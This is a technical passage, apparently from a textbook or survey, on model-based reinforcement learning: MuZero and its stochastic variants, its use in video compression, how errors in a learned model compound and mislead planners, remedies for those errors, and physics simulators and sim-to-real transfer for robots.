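This can be reconciled with the Go result, where search with the learned model worked as well as search with the rules. In Go, MuZero kept both its policy guidance and its value network, and it had vastly more training. The games used to measure its rating were also ordinary contests between strong programs, so it rarely had to judge strange moves. The Go test shows that a learned model can support deep search in familiar positions, but it provides little evidence about plans that depart from what the agent usually does,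 which are often the plans an engineer most wants from a planner.

### Chance and larger sets of actions

MuZero's dynamics function returns exactly one next state, which works for Go but not for games with dice. Suppose a fair coin is about to land and the player will then choose A or B, where A gives a reward of 10 after heads and B gives a reward of 10 after tails. A player who sees the coin before choosing always gets 10. A model with a single next state has to represent heads and tails as the same state, so a search that averages correctly over the coin values both A and B at 5 and undervalues the player's position by half.

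Stochastic MuZero splits each transition into two steps, as its co-developer Schrittwieser explains in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022). The agent's action leads to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between states and afterstates. At a state, the search picks an action with the usual formula, and at an afterstate, it draws a random outcome using probabilities the model has learned.

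Nobody tells the program what the chance outcomes are. During training, an extra network assigns one of a fixed set of codes to what happened next, while the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate alone. The program ended up using 21 codes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one in Go, because nothing in Go depends on chance.

Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as the original MuZero. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, it beat the best earlier programs, all of which had access to the game's simulator. In backgammon, it used a much smaller search to outplay the top setting of GNU Backgammon, which examines several million positions per move.

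The randomness of dice is easy to learn, however, because there are few outcomes, their probabilities never change, and a program can observe millions of rolls. A person's reaction to a robot has none of these properties. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) took a step toward modeling such reactions by treating a chess opponent as part of the environment and searching over its possible replies. The method clearly beat a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of recorded games, but a chess opponent still has only a short list of possible replies.

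Another extension, Sampled MuZero, handles large numbers of actions by considering only a sample of them at each step, so it can control a motor that can turn by any amount. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes LightZero, a 2023 toolkit for testing planners like these on a wider range of problems. It suggests wireless networks as a setting where modelling chance matters, because users move about and data traffic is unpredictable. These extensions remove limits in the algorithm, but the agent still needs enough experience to learn an accurate model.

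### Video compression

MuZero's best-documented use outside games is at YouTube, where it helps compress videos. An encoder, the program that compresses a video, uses a setting from 0 to 255 to control how coarsely each frame is compressed. Finer settings look better but use more data. The choices depend on one another because the whole video has to stay within a target size and later frames are encoded by reference to earlier ones. If the encoder uses too much data on a quiet opening, too little is left for the action at the end.

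Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero to choose these settings for libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder. They compared each encoding's quality and size with a running average from MuZero's earlier attempts at the same video and target size. MuZero gained a point for improving and lost one for doing worse, and keeping within the size limit took priority over quality.

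On 3,062 test clips, the better of two MuZero versions needed 6.28% less data than libvpx's own method for the same quality, and the other needed 4.72% less. These figures use a quality measure based on the numerical difference between the original and compressed pixels. With VMAF, a measure meant to reflect what viewers perceive, the savings were only 1.88% and 0.53%. The better MuZero version exceeded the target size in 16% of tests, compared with 64% for libvpx.

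DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. Anton Zhernov, one of the developers, told Fortune (2022) that it was "one tiny step into the real world".

The task suited MuZero unusually well. A computer can encode the same video repeatedly from the same starting point, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time. Training used 20,000 short videos, five target sizes and 400 million frames. If the videos averaged 150 frames, MuZero encoded each one about 27 times at each target size. It trained with the same encoder software that would later be used for the real work, so it didn't need an approximate simulator. MuZero also received statistics about every frame in the video before making its first choice, whereas a robot has no such summary of what it will meet that day.

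MuZero had to handle videos it had never encountered, and the live result suggests that it could. But the standard training objective wasn't enough. Mandhane and colleagues also had to train the network to predict the quality and size of the last frame and of the whole video. Without these predictions, it didn't learn the encoder's behaviour well enough for the search to work. Predicting only the reward, value and policy may be sufficient in theory, but a single win or loss at the end of each video gives a network very little to learn from.

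MuZero also didn't plan during the tests. It ran 200 simulations per decision in training, but searching at every frame would have made encoding too slow, so the team let the policy network choose the settings on its own. In the terms of the first section, planning helped to train a policy in advance. Mandhane and colleagues didn't compare MuZero with a model-free program trained on the same videos, so it's unclear from their results how much of the 6.28% came from the learned model.

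## How errors in a model turn into bad plans

MuZero's learned model grew less accurate with every step it predicted, and it was least accurate on sequences of actions that the agent rarely chose. Both problems can affect any planner with an imperfect model, and theorists have worked out how much harm they can do. A model can also be accurate on average and still rank the wrong action first.

### Each prediction builds on the last

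In a rollout, the model bases each prediction on the previous one, so a mistake in one step carries over into all the later ones. Suppose that in every state, for every action, the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next states. After one step, the predicted and real distributions of states overlap by at least 99%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that each further step preserves at least 99% of the remaining overlap. That guarantees an overlap of 95% after 5 steps, but only 61% after 50 steps and 37% after 100.

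The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns such errors into a limit on how wrong the model can be about value. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward of any step, and $\delta$ the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then for every policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$,

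$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the true value and $\hat V$ is the value according to the model. In words, a model that is nearly right about every single step is also nearly right about the value of every policy, but the possible error grows quickly with the horizon.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, a rough count of the future steps that matter under discounting. It is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An error in the reward can recur at every step, so the lemma multiplies it by the effective horizon. A wrong transition can also happen at any step, and it can make every later reward prediction wrong, so the lemma multiplies its error by the effective horizon twice.

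For long horizons, the original lemma is far too pessimistic. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\delta$ at 0.05, it allows an error of 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 5% of its probability at every step, even when none is left to misplace. Lobel and Parr's version tracks the overlap instead:

$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

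This gives 83 for the same figures, and they prove that no smaller limit holds in general. Their proof uses an example much like this one. A machine that never breaks down earns 1 per step, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the machine's true value is 100, but this error of one percentage point lowers the model's estimate to about 50.

Errors in a model's value estimates cause a loss only if they lead the planner to choose a worse policy. The model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the planner picks, so the loss is at most the sum of those two errors, which is at most twice the limit above. For the cart's 5% model, the two errors add up to 3 per trip, and the actual loss is 1.

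Prediction errors can still compound when a planner replans after each action, because each new plan relies on predictions over the full horizon. The 2026 survey *World Models* lists compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges.

### Searching favours overrated plans

The simulation lemma limits the error for each policy separately. But a planner compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which biases the result upward even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose the cart has 9,000 possible routes, all truly worth 6, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 10, but the cart will still get 6 from that route.

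With $N$ candidates and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner looks better than it is by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

or roughly $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000 candidates. The formula runs a little high, and the exact average is nearer $3.8\sigma$. Researchers call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. It grows slowly with the size of the search, since quadrupling the candidates to 36,000 raises the figure only to $4.6\sigma$, but it is proportional to the size of the errors.

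The optimizer's curse is weaker when the candidate plans differ widely in true value, because a plan that is much better than the others can be chosen even if the model doesn't overestimate it. An error that shifts every plan's estimated value by the same amount doesn't change which plan is chosen.

The figure of 9,000 comes from *Search or Scoring?* (2026), in which Jia, Liu and colleagues studied planners that use visual models. These models predict how the features of a camera image will change, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In each of 30 rounds, it draws 300 action sequences and keeps the 10 best, then draws the next round's sequences around them. Because the later draws depend on the model's earlier errors, the formula doesn't strictly apply, and Jia and colleagues treated it as a prediction to test.

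They used simulated tasks with a known solution and, whenever the planner failed, checked how the model scored that solution. If it scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault. If one of the planner's failed candidates scored better, the model's scoring was at fault. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search was at fault in 17 of 20 failures with one of the models. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model never scored the known solution best.

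Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only where the search had caused the failures. Jia and colleagues also reduced the numerical precision of the PushT models without changing the task or the planner, and the failures became scoring failures. This is fairly direct evidence that the model's accuracy determines whether more search is worth the extra computation.

### Accurate on average, wrong about the choice

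A model trained to predict accurately may not rank the best action first, a problem researchers call *objective mismatch*. Suppose a cart never skids on dry ground but has a true 20% chance of skidding on wet paving, and only 10 of 10,000 recorded trips crossed wet paving.

| Model | Chance of a skid, dry | Chance of a skid, wet | Average error | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 0.015 points | Shortcut (wrong) |
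| B | 1% | 19% | 1 point | Detour (right) |

Model A's average error is less than a sixtieth of Model B's, so Model A would score better on any ordinary test using the recorded trips. But nearly all of those trips were easy to predict, and Model A is wrong about the one question the planner has to answer.

Jia and colleagues found a severe case of wrong ranking in Metaworld. They applied the planner's scoring method to pairs of one success and one failure, picked at random. The method gave the success the better score 94% of the time when it used the simulator's actual images, but only 54% of the time when it used the model's predictions of those images. Chance alone would give 50%. The scoring method was sound, but the model's predictions had lost the difference between success and failure. In one task, for example, the model predicted an open door when the door in the simulator stayed half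 open.

Training a model on rewards and values, as MuZero does, is one response to objective mismatch, though only a partial one.

### What it means for a model to be exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, builds a definition on ranking. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when $T$ determines the transitions. The real dynamics $T$ and the planner's model $T'$ are *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

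$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The definition requires only that there be two policies, one of which is better in reality while the other is better according to the model. The cart's 5% model meets this definition because it ranks the shortcut above the detour, even though the detour is the better route. *Model exploitation* usually means that a planner finds such a pair and chooses the wrong policy because the model overrates it.

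By the main theorem, exploitability is almost unavoidable on a rich set of policies. A set is rich if it contains some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. On such a set, a model is not exploitable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or in the trivial case where either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value.

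For any policy, the proof compares the small change in action probabilities that raises the real value fastest with the one that raises the model's value fastest. If the two changes point in different directions, some change improves the policy in reality but makes it worse in the model. A small step forward and a small step back along that change give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the rankings must agree everywhere, because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions can't match in one region and differ in another.

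Planners can't avoid ranking errors by considering only good policies. If a model ranks any two policies in the wrong order, it also misranks some pair of policies that are close to the best, however close they are required to be.

But a reversed pair can be harmless. Suppose each trip offers two separate shortcuts, and the first gains 1 and the second gains 2, but the model has these values swapped. The cart does best by taking both, in reality and in the model, so the planner loses nothing. The model is still exploitable, because it ranks taking only the first above taking only the second. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to threaten safety. Its theorem also doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a finite list of policies, and which conditions would protect such a planner is still an open question.

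A wrong reward function can cause the same kind of reversal as a wrong model. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the stated reward and badly on what the designers wanted. The paper shows how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, by constructing a reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies. The opposite conversion sometimes fails. If the reward depends only on the action and no policy depends on the state, the transition model doesn't affect value, so an error in it cannot reverse the ranking of any policies.

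### How far ahead is safe?

The paper then ignores small reversals. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it counts a pair of policies only if reality prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. If the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

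This is the *safe horizon*, with $\delta$ defined as in the simulation lemma. If the tolerance is 1, which is the most reward a single step can bring, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

| Model error $\delta$ | Safe effective horizon, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. Even within the safe horizon, the model's value for each policy can be off by up to 1. By Lobel and Parr's argument about loss, the policy with the highest value in the model could therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2.

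The formula describes the worst case. In the paper's example, one action is harmless and the other has a probability $\delta$ of ending all future rewards, but the model swaps them. Nobody can guarantee a longer horizon from $\delta$ alone, because the model might be wrong in exactly this way, though most models will not be. A planner that looks beyond the safe horizon loses the guarantee but may still do well. MuZero played better Go the longer it searched, even though its model had no such guarantee.

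The formula is hard to apply because $\delta$ is the largest error for any state and action, including those the planner would never choose, so one badly modelled corner of the yard limits the horizon for the whole yard. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and this measure of error works poorly for continuous quantities. If the cart always stops at 2.000 metres and the model predicts 2.001, the predicted state never occurs and $\delta$ is 1, even though the error would probably be harmless.

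An engineer also has to measure $\delta$, which can take many trials. To be 95% confident that a single action in a single state has a probability of causing an accident below 0.0001, the engineer needs about 30,000 trials of that action in that state without an accident.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers rarely know $\delta$, so they use methods that limit the damage without requiring it, such as keeping rollouts short. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a policy on short rollouts that begin in states the agent has visited in the real environment. Small errors compound little over so few steps.

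A short rollout may end before anything important happens, so the agent has to rely on a learned value estimate for the rest, and that estimate can also be wrong. Short rollouts also stay close to past experience, so they provide little information about parts of the yard the cart has never visited. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ has a similar effect to shortening the rollouts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that a planner with little data should use a shorter effective horizon. This reduces mistakes caused by errors in the model but adds mistakes caused by giving too little weight to the future.

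Another remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains several neural networks on different random resamples of the same data and evaluates each plan with all of them. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. A plan that one network overrates by chance will usually get lower scores from the others. If the errors of five networks were independent, averaging their scores would reduce the standard deviation of the error from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt5$, and the optimizer's curse for 9,000 candidates would fall from $4.3\sigma$ to $1.9\sigma$.

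Five networks need about five times as much computing as one, which matters when the planner has to act many times a second. Their errors also aren't independent, since the networks learn from the same experience. If all the data come from a dry summer, all five can wrongly predict that skids are rare.

Penalties for uncertainty go a step further. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, are meant for agents that must learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. MOPO replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

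$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL instead sends a rollout to a bad final state as soon as it reaches a transition the model is too unsure about. This method comes with strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

The same idea can change the cart's route. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of a skid at 2%, 5%, 12%, 20% and 31%. The average is 14%, so the shortcut is worth 6.2, slightly more than the detour's 6. But the networks' values for the shortcut range from 8.6 to 2.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation, the shortcut's value drops to 4.1 and the cart takes the detour.

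This is the right decision if the true chance is 20%. If it is 5%, the cart gives up 2 on every trip and can't discover the mistake, because it never tries the shortcut. The designer also has to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, the planner can still exploit the model's errors, and if it is too large, the agent will mostly repeat what is in the recordings. When experiments are easy and safe, as they are for a program playing a video game but not for a lorry on ice, the opposite policy can work better. R-Max, a method from 2002, treats unfamiliar actions as promising so that the agent tries them and learns what they do.

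Sometimes it is best to stop using the model. In Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found the 30 recorded demonstrations that best matched the current task and carried out the average of their actions. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. Averaging only works if someone has already demonstrated something similar. In PushT, where the model's scoring was reliable, starting the search from the demonstrations worked better.

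### Can there be an adequate model at all?

All the remedies except the last assume that the model is good enough to be useful somewhere. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton doubt that any fixed model can remain good enough in a complex environment. Their *big world hypothesis*, as summarised in the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's notice of a talk by Javed (Amii, 2023), is that for many problems the world is "multiple orders of magnitude larger than ...", so the agent can't even represent the best policy or the correct values.

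Sutton defends the hypothesis in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He considers it obvious because the world contains many other agents, each with its own mind. He calls any simulation of the world "microscopic". On this view, every model is a severe approximation. The most useful model fits the part of the world where the agent is now, and the agent has to keep adjusting the model as it moves.

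Neither Javed nor Sutton objects to planning. Javed wants agents to plan with models they have learned themselves, because agents can correct those models from experience, whereas engineers have to notice and repair every fault in a simulator they built. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and do well, Javed asked how many engineers that had taken. This is a reasonable point about engineering effort, but it doesn't show that an adequate simulator is impossible. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

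Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as part of the environment, whose dynamics must run it as a computer runs a program. The environment is always larger than the agent. They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but only by their own measure, which favours behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's experience. A parcel cart doesn't need increasingly complex behaviour. Its model can leave out nearly all of the world and still be adequate for one yard, at least until the yard changes.

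A sufficiently capable agent can't avoid the problem by doing without a model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long goals must already contain a model of its environment, whether or not anyone trained it to have one. Their result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

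Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the cart must choose between turning left and then crossing the wet paving 100 times with at most $k$ skids, or turning right and then crossing it 100 times with more than $k$ skids. If the chance of a skid is 20%, a competent cart turns right when $k$ is 10 and left when $k$ is 30, and it switches at about 20. An observer can work out the chance of a skid by seeing only the first turn for each value of $k$, and can use similar choices to recover every other transition.

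If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ successive parts, and its chance of success is always at least $1-f$ times the best possible, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

For a skid probability of 20%, a perfect agent and goals with 101 parts, that is 5.7 percentage points. If the agent succeeds half as often as a perfect one, it is 8 points. The theorem assumes a finite, fully visible environment whose probabilities never change and in which every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that act at random, although the model recovered from a random agent is less accurate.

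Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, because such agents can act perfectly without their choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

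Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Model-free training can still produce a general agent, but that agent will have learned a model implicitly. The proof shows that the model's information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The model may also be inaccurate where safety depends on it. For an accident with a probability of one in a thousand, the model recovered from the same perfect agent with 101-part goals is only guaranteed to be accurate to within 4.5 in a thousand. Its estimate of the risk could be zero or five times the true level.

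The theorem is compatible with the big world hypothesis because it shows what a general agent must contain, not that anyone can build one. If no adequate model of an environment is possible, the theorem implies that no agent can be reliably competent at long, varied tasks there. Richens and colleagues accept this, and expect agents in such environments to need some learning during use, at a rate limited by how fast the agents can interact with the world. The cart, for example, would have to learn about skids from its own experience of them.

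## Robots and hand-written physics simulators

Engineers don't need a robot to discover the laws of motion from its own experience, because physicists wrote them down centuries ago. They can put these laws into a *physics engine*, a program that calculates how simulated objects move, and use it as a given model. The difficulty is in the numbers. A block that slides across a level table at speed $v$ stops after

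$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the friction force to the force pressing the surfaces together. At 1 m/s, the block stops after about 17 cm if the coefficient is 0.3 and about 25 cm if it is 0.2. The law is the same in both cases, but a robot with the wrong coefficient will reach for the block in the wrong place.

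### One step of a physics engine

A physics engine stores the position and velocity of every object and moves them all forward by a short time step $h$, typically a few milliseconds. Each step has four parts:

1. **Find the contacts.** Check which objects touch or overlap, using simplified shapes such as spheres and convex blocks.
2. **Add up the known forces,** $f$. These include gravity and the forces that a model of the motors gives for the robot's current command.
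3. **Solve for the contact impulses,** $\lambda$, which stop objects from passing through each other and resist sliding.
4. **Update the motion.** The new velocity is $v' = v + M^{-1}(hf + J^{\top}\lambda)$, where $M$ contains the masses and $J$ describes where and in which direction each contact acts. The new position is the old one plus $hv'$.

With a friction coefficient of 0.3 and steps of 10 milliseconds, the simulated block stops after 16.5 cm instead of 17 cm. Steps of 1 millisecond cut the error to half a millimetre but require ten times the computation. The error from the friction coefficient was more than 8 cm, and smaller steps do not reduce it.

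Contact is the hardest part to compute. Two objects can push each other apart but not pull, and they push only when they touch. If $\phi$ is the gap between them and $f_n$ the force pressing them together, then

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad f_n \ge 0, \qquad \phi f_n = 0.$$

Friction can supply any sideways force up to $\mu f_n$, the friction coefficient times the normal force. The surfaces stick below that limit and slide at it. When five fingers hold a cube, every contact force depends on the others, so a physics engine has to solve for all of them together. The equations also change whenever a finger touches the cube or lets go.

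A simulator's rules for contact don't always give exactly one answer. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, cites the example of a rigid rod sliding on rough ground, which has no consistent solution in some positions and several in others. He also cites a study of contact solvers which concluded that "all existing solutions compromise either accuracy, robustness, or efficiency".

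Physics engines simplify contact in different ways. One method, which *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) traces to Anitescu and Potra in 1997, replaces the circular limit on friction with a polygon to make the equations easier to solve. If the polygon is a square inside the circle, the friction limit is exact at the corners but 29% too low midway between them. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes three other approaches. Drake treats contacts as stiff springs with damping. MuJoCo solves a smoothed version of the problem, which is fast but can make sliding objects behave unphysically. Bullet can stop after a fixed number of iterations and use an unfinished answer.

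*ComFree-Sim* (2026) explains that Bullet and several other early physics engines came from animation and games, where motion only has to look right. Developers have since adapted engines to run on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of robots at once.

### What the engine leaves out

Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and motors as if they produced the requested force immediately. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists what this omits. Real robot arms bend and vibrate, gears have slack, and parts wear out. A battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors are weakest when the load is heaviest. Messages between the computer and the motors arrive late, and manufacturers often add filters and safety limits that the robot's developers can't inspect.

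Training can make these omissions more harmful, because a policy may learn to exploit them. The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a robot uses behaviour from a simulator in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that this gap can be small even when the simulator's physics has large errors, provided the policy tolerates them.

### The same push, 2,000 times

In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) tested how predictable a simple contact is under laboratory conditions. An industrial robot pushed a square steel block, 9 cm wide, in a straight line for 15 cm at 2 cm per second. The pusher touched the block off-centre, so the block turned as it slid. The robot repeated this push 2,000 times, and the team tested four surfaces and compared the results with a simple simulator.

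| Surface | Spread in final position | Spread in final angle | Distance from average result to simulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delrin (hard plastic) | 3.4 mm | 1.3° | 47 mm |
| ABS (hard plastic) | 5.5 mm | 3.2° | 31 mm |
| Plywood | 8.1 mm | 4.2° | 6 mm |
| Polyurethane (rubbery) | 11.7 mm | 4.5° | 13 mm |

The spreads are standard deviations. For position, they are between 5% and 12.5% of the distance the block moved. On ABS, the final positions also formed at least three clusters, so a model that predicts a single bell curve around the average would describe them inaccurately.

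The simulator made the same prediction for all four surfaces, and it was furthest off on Delrin, where the block behaved most consistently. Better equations or parameters could correct an error like that, but they couldn't remove the variation between pushes that look identical in the robot's measurements. A planner can only allow for that variation, or observe the block again after a short push and correct its course.

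Yu and colleagues also measured friction directly by dragging the block around in a loose cage. The coefficient varied from place to place on the same sheet of material. On new Delrin, it fell from 0.16 to 0.12 over 100 passes as the block polished the surface. On polyurethane, it varied with direction by a factor of about 1.5 and rose to about 1.0 at high speeds. The single constant $\mu$ in most simulators is therefore an approximation even for one block on one table.

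### Measuring the parameters

The most direct way to improve a simulator is *system identification*. Engineers send the same commands to the real robot and the simulated one, then adjust the simulator's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the difference between their movements:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t \lVert x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

A single trial could be enough to estimate the sliding block's coefficient of friction. If the block starts at 1 m/s and stops after 20 cm, the coefficient is about 0.25. But if the table has an unnoticed downward slope of one degree in that direction, the true coefficient is about 0.27. The fitted value is too low because the slope helped the block along. It still correctly predicts another slide in the same direction, but if the robot sends the block back up the table at the same speed, the block will stop after less than 18 cm instead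 of the predicted 20.

Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, used system identification for the three-fingered hands of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The heavily geared fingers moved quite differently in simulation than on the real robot, so the team recorded the real hand closing and opening, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and fitted the joints' stiffness, damping and effective inertia to match the recorded motion. They also had to align the simulated camera with the real one, because the camera's position varies between robots of the same model and can drift over time.

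Measurement works best for the robot itself, because engineers can test it as often as they like. Measuring every object the robot might pick up is harder.

### Training in many simulators at once

If engineers can't measure a parameter, they can train a policy to cope with a range of values. In *domain randomization*, every practice run uses a simulator with different settings, drawn from a distribution $p(\theta)$, and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

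$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[J_\theta(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with settings $\theta$.

One fixed behaviour may not work for the whole range of friction. Suppose a robot has to slide the block so that it stops between 17 and 23 cm away, and the friction coefficient can be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. A starting speed that takes the block 23 cm when the coefficient is 0.2 takes it only about 15 cm when it is 0.3, so no single speed works for both. A policy with a memory can do better by using the result of the first slide to adjust the second. It can learn to do this by training across many simulators, without anyone programming the adjustment.

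In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a humanoid robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). An ordinary program used the cube's exact rules to work out which faces to turn. A learned policy then had to make each turn with the fingers, and for this the team had only a very rough simulation in MuJoCo. The policy trained in that simulation beforehand and didn't search through it while handling the real cube.

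The simulated cube had 26 separate pieces, which could overlap slightly under pressure. It jammed too easily when its edges were perfectly sharp, so the team bevelled them. They calibrated the hand carefully and added simulated tendons to reproduce how the real finger joints bend, but they matched the cube's physics only roughly and relied on randomization for the rest.

Training began in a single simulator set to values measured on the real hand. The program widened a parameter's range whenever the policy did well enough at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly. By the end, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

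The team tested the hand by giving it a solved cube and having it apply a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube from the scrambled position. This required 43 successful operations in a row, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Each version had ten attempts.

| Training | How the hand tracked the cube's faces | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
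| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. It also depends on how many operations had to go right. If the operations succeed or fail independently, a hand needs to be about 96% reliable at each one to complete all 43 in 20% of attempts. At 99% reliability, it would succeed in about two-thirds of attempts.

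The policy learned to adjust during use. In simulation, it took about 1.6 seconds less per flip after handling a cube for a while, and when the team changed the physics partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. Another network could correctly predict from the contents of the policy's memory whether the cube was larger than average more than 80% of the time.

Performance in simulation did not reliably predict performance on the real hand. On an easier task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 target positions, a policy with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 in reality. The best policy with automatic ranges averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 in reality.

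The hardware also kept changing. Tendons and other parts broke, and the team redesigned several of them, lowered the limits on motor force, and extended the rubber on the fingertips. When they ran an earlier policy for the block task on the modified hand, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They attribute the drop to changes in both the hand and the simulation. A policy that works on a robot today may therefore need retraining after a repair.

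### Learning a correction from real data

Randomization can vary the parameters of a simulator, but it can't easily supply an effect that the equations omit. One solution is to keep the simulator and train a network on its errors, so that the prediction becomes

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t),$$

where $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's prediction and $g$ is the learned correction. This usually needs less real data than learning the whole model, because the simulator already accounts for most of the movement. Aljalbout and colleagues mention corrections for the air forces on a fast drone and for a soft, air-powered arm.

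*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) turns a simulator into a learned model that a robot can plan with and then retrain. The method, SimDist, first trains an expert policy in simulation. It then generates a large set of simulated movements by the expert and by earlier, less skilled versions of it, with random disturbances added. It uses this data to train networks that encode the robot's observations, predict the next states, and estimate rewards and values.

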